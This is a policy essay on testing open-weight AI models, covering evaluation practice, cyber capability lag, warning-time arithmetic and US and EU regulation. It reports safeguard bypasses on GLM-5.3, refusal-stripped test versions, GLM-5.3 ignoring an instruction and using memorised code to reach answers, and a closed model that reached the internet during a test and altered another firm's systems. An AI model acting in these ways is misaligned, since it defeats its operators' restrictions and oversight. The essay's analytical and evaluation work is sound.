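Few developers come close to that standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, proposed four criteria for testing open-weight models in proportion to their particular risks. It then examined the evaluations of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

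A low score could mean that the reviewers' own criteria were too strict, but a simpler count supports the same conclusion. Casper and colleagues read the documents released with the most popular model family from each of the ten organisations whose 2025 models were downloaded most. Six at least mentioned removing unsafe training data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with the weights. None described training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracking modified copies. Developers may do these things without writing about them, and the two reviews aren't fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both. Still, it would be odd for nine organisations to run expensive safety tests and not report them.

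Outside experts helped improve the risk testing of gpt-oss when OpenAI consulted them before the release. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and other experts to review its plans. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had incorporated nine. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. One of these was to check the results on ProtocolQA, a biology test that could have decided whether OpenAI classed the model as highly capable. However, the review happened because OpenAI wanted it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the developer alone decides whether to release weights, and that no shared standards guide the decision.

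State evaluators are not automatically faster than private ones. CAISI had to wait for GLM-5.2's weights like everyone else, and a private group that started the same day could have finished first. Timely testing depends on early access, which METR got without being part of any government.

Other researchers want to make that kind of access routine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call assessments that rely on public information "valuable but insufficient", because outsiders often can't tell how a company ran a test or whether it left out bad results. They propose private auditors who would inspect a company much as accountants do, with access to its training processes, internal records and staff. One aim is to avoid depending entirely on governments being skilled and quick enough to protect the public. This is probably the most serious alternative to state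 testing, but it depends far more on confidential access than on openness. Published weights would give the auditors only one of the things they ask for. The government would still have a role, because officials would approve the standards of the body supervising the auditors.

### Would more money fix it?

A supporter of open models could accept all of this and reply that outsiders only lack money. That reply is partly persuasive. Test methods, like model weights, are close to a public good, so too few are likely to be developed. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost very little, and grants for computing time would let university teams run similar attacks on many more models, including larger ones.

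Governments can also make testing cheaper for everyone by sharing their software. In May 2024, UK AISI shared Inspect, its program for running evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*, researchers can use it to set up a series of tasks, let the model hold a long conversation or use tools, and have a second model grade the answers. They can also reuse parts of one test in the next and view the results in a web browser. The *Inspect* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists coding, reasoning and general knowledge among the abilities it can measure. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, told UKAuthority that fully open projects such as OLMo and Pythia had inspired the release.

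Unlike a grant, Inspect lets laboratories in different countries run the same test on the same software, so they can compare their results directly and look for the cause of any difference. UK AISI has since published a guide to its engineering methods, which its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes. In October 2026 it added Transect, which helps people follow the record of an AI agent's work and check their interpretation against it. The institute relies on Inspect for many of its own evaluations, which is a good reason to expect it to keep the software working. A government that closed its evaluator and paid only for outside research would have to find someone else with the same reason to maintain shared testing software.

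Funding wouldn't make developers share models early, and researchers with grants would still choose the questions that interest them. A ministry could address the second problem by paying a university to test every large open model within a month of its release, using an agreed set of tests. That might work very well, but the government would then be choosing the models, setting the tests and paying for the results, which amounts to state evaluation carried out by a contractor. The reply is therefore a good argument for employing outsiders, but it doesn't show that the state can stop testing.

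### Tests that need secrecy

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways for experts to test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or attack a computer network. They can give the model questions and tasks that a computer marks, ask specialists to play the attacker, or run a trial that measures how much the model helps people. Outsiders already do a lot of the first kind of testing, including a test with 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, written by virologists with doctorates. The other two kinds are more likely to produce something that nobody should publish, such as a record of a specialist getting working instructions out of a model. Keeping such details secret may prevent harm, but as with CAISI's private tests, other scientists then can't easily check the work.

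Switzerland's Apertus is a good test of whether openness can replace state testing, because its developers publish almost everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the team still gave the candidate models to three outside evaluators before releasing version 1.5. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a private security firm, tested the models' hacking ability. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence ministry, assessed the overall risk. Spiez Lab, a government laboratory, tested whether the models could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

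The team's own staff also tested versions with the tendency to refuse removed, since refusals could hide a dangerous ability. CAISI had skipped this step with GLM-5.2. The team gave the people deciding on the release its full report on these tests and a recommendation from its head of safety and security.

A company ran the hacking tests, so a sensitive test doesn't always need a civil servant to run it. A private group can also keep its questions secret, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. Weapons tests are different because the right answers may be classified. Open research has to use substitutes such as WMDP-Bio, whose questions are safe to share because they aren't the dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues could show that filtering removes the knowledge the substitute tests for. But repeating the public test can't show whether a model that fails it would also fail the real one, so someone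 with a security clearance has to check.

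## What does an evaluation achieve if released weights cannot be recalled?

Spiez Lab and the other outside evaluators tested Apertus 1.5 while its developers could still hold it back. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had published the weights, so even an alarming result couldn't have taken the model away from people who already had it. Testing a published model can still be useful, because stopping a release is only one use of a test result.

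### Why a release is permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account, add a filter or switch the model off. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes these options as permanently lost once a developer releases the weights. People can copy the model, pass it on and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies will keep working.

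The model's built-in safeguards are no more durable. CAISI warns that people who run the weights themselves can get around them. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of the later GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The developer of a closed model could correct the same weakness for every customer at once, but Z.ai can only offer a corrected download, which a criminal has no reason to install.

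Test results can also go out of date even though the published file never changes. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to additional training. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of building attacks, and that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone with enough money and skill who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could have tried to improve it in the same way. CAISI's July scores therefore show what GLM-5.2 could do as published, which may be much less than it could do after further training.

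### How much risk does one release add?

If existing models already let criminals do the same damage, an irreversible release may still do little harm. That is the reason for measuring marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

The hard part is deciding what would happen without the release. Suppose a country would suffer 100 serious computer break-ins a year if criminals had no AI, and 130 with the models they can already download. If a company publishes a new model on 1 January, the number rises to 140. The increase is 40 compared with a world without AI, but 10 compared with today's models. If a rival would publish an equally capable model in July anyway, the country would suffer about 135 break-ins that year without the January release, so the release adds only about 5.

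The figure of 40 may help a government decide whether to restrict all such models, but most of that harm would happen without the new one. The smaller figures are fairer to the developer, but they can mislead a government that looks at one release at a time. Five releases that each add 10 break-ins would raise the total from 130 to 180, and a rule that allowed any release adding fewer than 15 would allow all five. Two companies could also each cite the other's planned release to claim that their own is nearly harmless. An evaluator can guard against this by comparing every new model with a fixed set of older models, as well as with the latest ones.

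The choice of baseline matters a lot for real models too. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 therefore added a good deal of hacking ability if the baseline is open-weight models, but none if it includes the best closed models. Closed models belong in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use them for hacking. Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, which suggests that many attackers can't use closed models this way.

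Defenders also gain from a release, which reduces its marginal risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards prevented leading American models from helping. If defenders benefit more than attackers, the marginal risk is negative. Benchmark scores can't settle which side benefits more, because they measure what a model can do, not how many attacks people carry out or prevent.

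### Deciding, warning and advising

A test result can help a developer or a government decide whether to release a model, provided it comes before the weights are public. Even after release, it can warn defenders, such as software makers and hospitals, about attacks they will soon face, and help buyers and hosts decide whether to use the model or offer it to others.

Advice to buyers can be useful months after a model's release. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the published version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

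Another of Irregular's experiments matters more to a company that wants to use GLM-5.3. The researchers explicitly told the model not to output code it had memorised, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably such models follow restrictions before giving them more access or autonomy. A bank could still act on that advice at the end of October, about two months after the model became available for anyone to download, by keeping GLM-5.3 away from its payment system.

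An evaluation can also exaggerate a model's danger if the model remembers the software used in the test. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, without forbidding it to use its memory. Remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful attempts that the researchers reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software.

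Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. The evaluation came far too late to influence the release, but it let Japanese companies check Z.ai's own figures against those of a body that doesn't sell models.

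### How far behind are open-weight models?

Defenders can get early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do by watching closed models. If the best closed model learns to break into company networks in January, an open-weight model will probably be able to do the same some months later. UK AISI tried to measure this delay, called the capability gap, for hacking.

It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with up to three years' experience in security, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was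 five months older.

UK AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step network attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on that test. AISI's range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than open-weight models in general.

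Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the lag again in October, after the release of GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as high on their combined hacking index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
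| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Almost 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in general | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

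The first and fifth rows come from groups that tested different models on different tasks, so they don't prove that the gap widened between July and October. Long attacks seem to be harder for open-weight models than short puzzles. UK AISI can't tell whether the models get stuck because they lack the hacking skill for the next step or lose track of a long plan. It puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

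An open model's lag behind closed models may not show up on the test its developer chooses. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the newer closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build the attack, it trailed both. A government that wants to know how long defenders have to prepare should pay more attention to tests that resemble a complete attack.

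When open-weight models trail closed models by a few months, the gap in ability depends on how fast closed models are improving. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind about a third as long. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. UK AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

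Lower prices partly offset the lag. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt, though repetition won't help much if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### How much warning remains?

UK AISI calls the lag a preparation time for defenders, but they can't use all of it. They first have to learn what the closed model can do, and then repair their software. A rough calculation is:

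warning left = lag − testing time − repair time

The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after that model came out, so one month is a realistic testing time. Repair time can range from days for a browser that updates itself to months for a hospital that has to wait for a chance to shut down an old system. The table shows how many months of the lag remain after testing and repair under different assumptions.

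| Lag | Repairs take 1 month | Repairs take 3 months | Repairs take 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 7 months | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 months | 8 | 6 | 3 |

A negative number means that attackers have the open-weight model before the repairs are finished. With a ten-month lag, the top of UK AISI's 2025 range, even a hospital that needed six months for repairs would finish three months before attackers had the model. With a four-month lag, it would be exposed for three months.

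If evaluators get the closed model a month before its release, the testing time falls to zero and every number in the table rises by one. If they start testing only when the open-weight model appears, they have no lag to use. An organisation that needs three months for repairs would then be exposed for four months, one for testing and three for repairs. The best protection against a dangerous open-weight model therefore comes largely from testing closed models. Evaluators still need to test open-weight models to measure the lag.

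Anthropic used this kind of head start when it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and argue that models with similar abilities have now reached everyone else. GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months after Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry's estimate suggests a longer delay of six to seven months, which would have started in early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right, because GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks but isn't as good at it as Mythos Preview. Defenders have to worry about the earlier date, because an attacker can use a weaker model if it is good enough.

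Security fixes can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed. Because Firefox is open source, its programmers publish a fix in the code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, report that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to build and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

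This was a controlled test, not a criminal campaign, but what it revealed about Firefox shows why the repair time in the calculation has to run until users install the update. The result is also useful to software makers, who can reduce the danger from GLM-5.3 without a recall by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out

Developers sometimes offer a model as a service before they publish its weights, so evaluators can still test it in time to influence the release. NIST dates the launch of GLM-5.3 to 14 August 2026. On the same day, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Axios reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people used or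 modified the model once the weights were released.

A researcher at Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, knew of no other Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The delay was meant to be temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with how OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at hacking.

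Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 34 days after the model's launch and about 20 days after the weights' release. It found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable at hacking. Even if CAISI had seen the model earlier, its public findings came too late to affect the release, though defenders and buyers could still use them.

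A two-week delay would have been enough for a partial test like that of Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI published a week after the model's launch. CAISI took 22 days to do its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2, so a government that wants the same depth before the weights are released would need either a longer delay or access before the launch.

When evaluators test a model through its developer's service, the developer can see the questions, and the evaluators can't fine-tune the weights to find out how dangerous a modified version would be. Z.ai could solve both problems by lending evaluators a copy of the weights in confidence. But it would still decide whether to publish them, because no American or British agency can order a company in Beijing to wait. If Fasano and colleagues' results are right, the two weeks did not produce strong safeguards.

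### Would banning a dangerous model work?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants governments to have more power than that. The American voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that any reason to review closed models also applies to open ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously because its weights would be public.

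He also argues that reviews are ineffective unless the government outlaws dangerous models that fail them. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, replies that people share published weights around the world within minutes. In his view, an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the model anyway.

MacCarthy answers that people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, or run models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. Hugging Face could remove a banned model's official page, but it would have more trouble finding renamed and modified copies, since it already struggles to find models that break its own rules. Removing a page also wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded, and they could share those without a hosting company.

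Enforcing a ban through cloud companies is more promising, because large models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about five Nvidia H200 processors, and few people own that many. A cloud company can easily remove a banned model from the ready-made models it offers. But if a customer rents an empty server and loads the weights herself, the company would have to inspect her private files to find out. Even then, she could change the weights slightly so that they no longer matched a list of banned files. She could also rent from a company in another country.

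This obstacle would also weaken over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors matched the best models within a year. If that continues, a ban that relies on cloud companies would delay many attackers by months, which is still valuable if defenders use the time to make repairs.

Peng is therefore mostly right about skilled criminals and foreign governments. But he treats the effect on law-abiding companies as purely a drawback, while part of MacCarthy's concern is the harm that ordinary use can cause. If a model ignores its instructions, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's test, keeping it out of banks and delivery companies prevents accidents even if every criminal has a copy. A ban would also take the model away from defenders. If the government had outlawed GLM-5.2, Hugging Face couldn't lawfully have used it to investigate its break-in.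 A ban on sensitive uses, with an exception for security work, would prevent many of the same accidents with fewer drawbacks.

MacCarthy's comparisons are less convincing. He likens the ban to gun control, but guns can't be copied quickly and for free, as model weights can. He also points out that people can strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. But the developer of a closed model controls the fine-tuning service and can shut it down, and the imitation is a different and often weaker model.

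A ban would work best before publication, against a developer that has to obey it. The United States could stop Meta from publishing Muse Spark 1.2 before any copies were in circulation. For foreign models, MacCarthy hopes for cooperation with China, and argues that the United States would have more leverage if every developer had to follow American safety rules to reach American customers. The threat of losing those customers is stronger against companies that sell access to their models than against those that give the weights away. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, so the developers would lose no direct income from either company if Congress barred their models from the American market.

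## How do the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom split the two tasks?

To impose a ban like the one MacCarthy proposes, a government must be able to order a developer not to publish a model's weights. The United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom don't yet require a general licence for publishing weights, but their other powers differ a good deal. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and China has drafted export rules that may require a licence for some releases. All four governments also fund open models or computers for their developers.

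### What the American order set up

The Trump administration endorsed both tasks early on. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. In the same plan, the administration asked the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, as Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) reported. CAISI ran a similar check a few months later by putting political questions to Kimi K2.

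President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony on 2 June 2026, almost a year after the plan. He had been due to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary programme built around it. A model above a set threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others from the Department of War. The Federal Register text doesn't list the Commerce Department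 among those the director must consult. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the wider programme, which is the country's main one for testing models before release. They must consult Commerce through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so NIST has only an advisory role.

The voluntary programme lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that protect power grids, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

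The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected security firms on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April. The government could start testing on 30 January, two months before the public release. Developers of open-weight models could follow the same schedule. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, giving security partners access before it published the weights.

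Two other parts of the order could make the results more useful. Section 2 creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations need the longest warning before an open-weight model catches up. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested clearinghouse funding for 2027.

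### Does the bar on licensing mean what it seems to?

The last part of section 3 bars anyone from treating the section as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials can still impose such requirements if other laws give them the power. A developer cannot sue to enforce the order, because its closing provisions say that it creates no legal rights against the government.

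US officials have already gone beyond asking companies to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest American models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to a reposted copy of the CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) treats the change as a transfer of power from the companies to the government.

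The official's denial may be formally correct, since no permit exists. But a company that needs the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

With an open-weight model, officials would have to apply this kind of pressure before publication, but the administration's voluntary framework doesn't cover open-weight models.

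### The framework leaves out open models

On 4 August 2026 officials showed the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The officials didn't publish it, so outsiders know it only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

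The order itself doesn't mention closed or open source. The officials who wrote the framework added that condition, and they could presumably remove it without a new order. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported that the administration told leading companies at the time that it wouldn't test open-weight models for safety. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, added that officials at the meeting said extending the framework to open-weight models was under consideration. The two reports are compatible if the first describes current policy and the second a possible change.

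The government continued to test open-weight models after their release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 six weeks after the meeting. The exclusion therefore seems to apply only to the review before release, the only stage at which a test could still lead a developer to hold back the weights.

Chinese laboratories were probably never going to join a voluntary American programme. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That may justify excluding Chinese open models, but it doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American ones. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, both attended the August meeting, and could have volunteered an open model for testing as easily as a closed one.

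Developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that open developers may face fewer obstacles than the leading closed developers, which would help them catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. A bank's security officer choosing between two models might well treat a government review as an endorsement, even if the government kept the findings secret. An optional review for open models would reduce that disadvantage.

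Participation also places demands on developers. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. The Congressional Research Service says companies may also face probing questions about their training data and model design. It warns that a government collection of sensitive details about many models would attract hackers. A large company can meet these demands more easily than a university team, and a team that has already published its data has less confidential information to protect.

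People of very different politics have criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is sound, because publishing the test questions would help developers train on the answers, while publishing the definition of a covered model would mainly help them find out whether they have one. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for its publication, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

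The White House hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late November, the two House chairmen were still asking for systematic evaluation of Chinese open-weight models. That suggests the possible extension to open models hadn't satisfied them, although an unpublished framework could change without the public knowing.

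### CAISI's agreements and the September accord

CAISI had early access to some models before the order. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't provide for making information about the tests public and didn't include every leading company. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI can't use them to stop a release.

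On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises about how they run themselves. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

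Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, so it covers some open-model developers that the framework leaves out, but Ai2, the Chinese laboratories and small developers didn't sign. The accord concerns companies' internal controls, so an auditor could approve Meta's procedures without testing a particular set of weights. In early December, Reuters reported that the White House had given the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for compulsory testing later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

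### What Congress might change

Only Congress could make testing compulsory for the whole industry, and several proposals would move toward that. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework for overseeing the most advanced models. Nolan reports that one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question, not in the national security apparatus. Civilian leadership would reverse the order's choice of the NSA director to decide which models matter.

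The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain AI systems before deployment. It mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and credit, so its tests would check for different faults from those CAISI found in GLM-5.2. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. The draft is only for comment, and Congress has passed none of these proposals.

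For open models, the wording of any such law would matter more than its general aim. Someone who uploads a file and never runs a service would be covered if the law required testing before "making a model available", but might not clearly be covered if it required testing before "deployment".

### American support for open models

The United States splits the two tasks among many more bodies than the other governments do. The National Science Foundation pays for OLMo and runs the NAIRR pilot, while CAISI, in the Commerce Department, tests models and the NSA sets the secret threshold. This gives the testers some independence from the funders, but it also leaves nobody clearly responsible for deciding how much the country should spend on open models.

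The administration's strategies have not settled that. In August 2026 the White House science office published a 24-page strategy on technology for national security, which lists 15 critical areas that the United States intends to lead. One is AI and autonomy, whose 12 subfields don't include open-weight AI. The document never mentions open weights or open-source software development (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission doesn't prove a change of policy, because the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the science office still owed a separate plan for AI, but the strategy gives agencies no reason to fund an open model.

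### Which duties do open models escape in Europe?

European law treats open and closed models differently, except when they are among the most powerful. The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10<sup>23</sup> training operations as a rough threshold for counting a language model as general-purpose. By the usual rule of thumb, the smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, so it would count. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which is below the threshold.

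Article 53 of the Act sets four main duties. The developer has to:

- keep technical documentation ready for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including owners' refusals to let anyone use their work for training;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

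The developer of a free and open-source model is exempt from the first two duties and, if based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a legal representative there. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and how to use it, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Act doesn't require developers to publish training data or code, so an open-weight model with a permissive licence can qualify. This makes the Act's definition of open source looser than the Open Source Initiative's.

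The two remaining duties, on copyright and training content, cover facts that people can't learn from a model's weights. Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers name the large public datasets they used and, for text collected from the web, list the top 10 per cent of websites by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer sites. A newspaper could use the list to find out whether a developer had copied its site, but a researcher couldn't search the training text for exam questions, because the developer publishes only a description of it.

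The Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences allow only research or require very large companies to negotiate separate terms. Llama licences have had the second condition, and some Chinese developers have introduced similar ones. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, for example by giving the weights only to paying customers. These limits give companies a modest reason to choose a truly open licence, at no cost to the taxpayer, but avoiding some paperwork may be worth less to them than protecting their business.

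### Open models with systemic risk

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its most advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then meet all the ordinary duties, test the model (including by simulating attacks on it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

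One reason the Act includes open models, according to its preamble, is that the steps the law requires may be harder to take once a developer has published the weights. Developers therefore have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. A company can often predict this from its training plan, so it may notify the Commission months before it publishes the weights. American officials drew the opposite conclusion and left open models out of their pre-release review. The European choice is easier to defend, because testing an open-weight model is much less useful once the weights are public.

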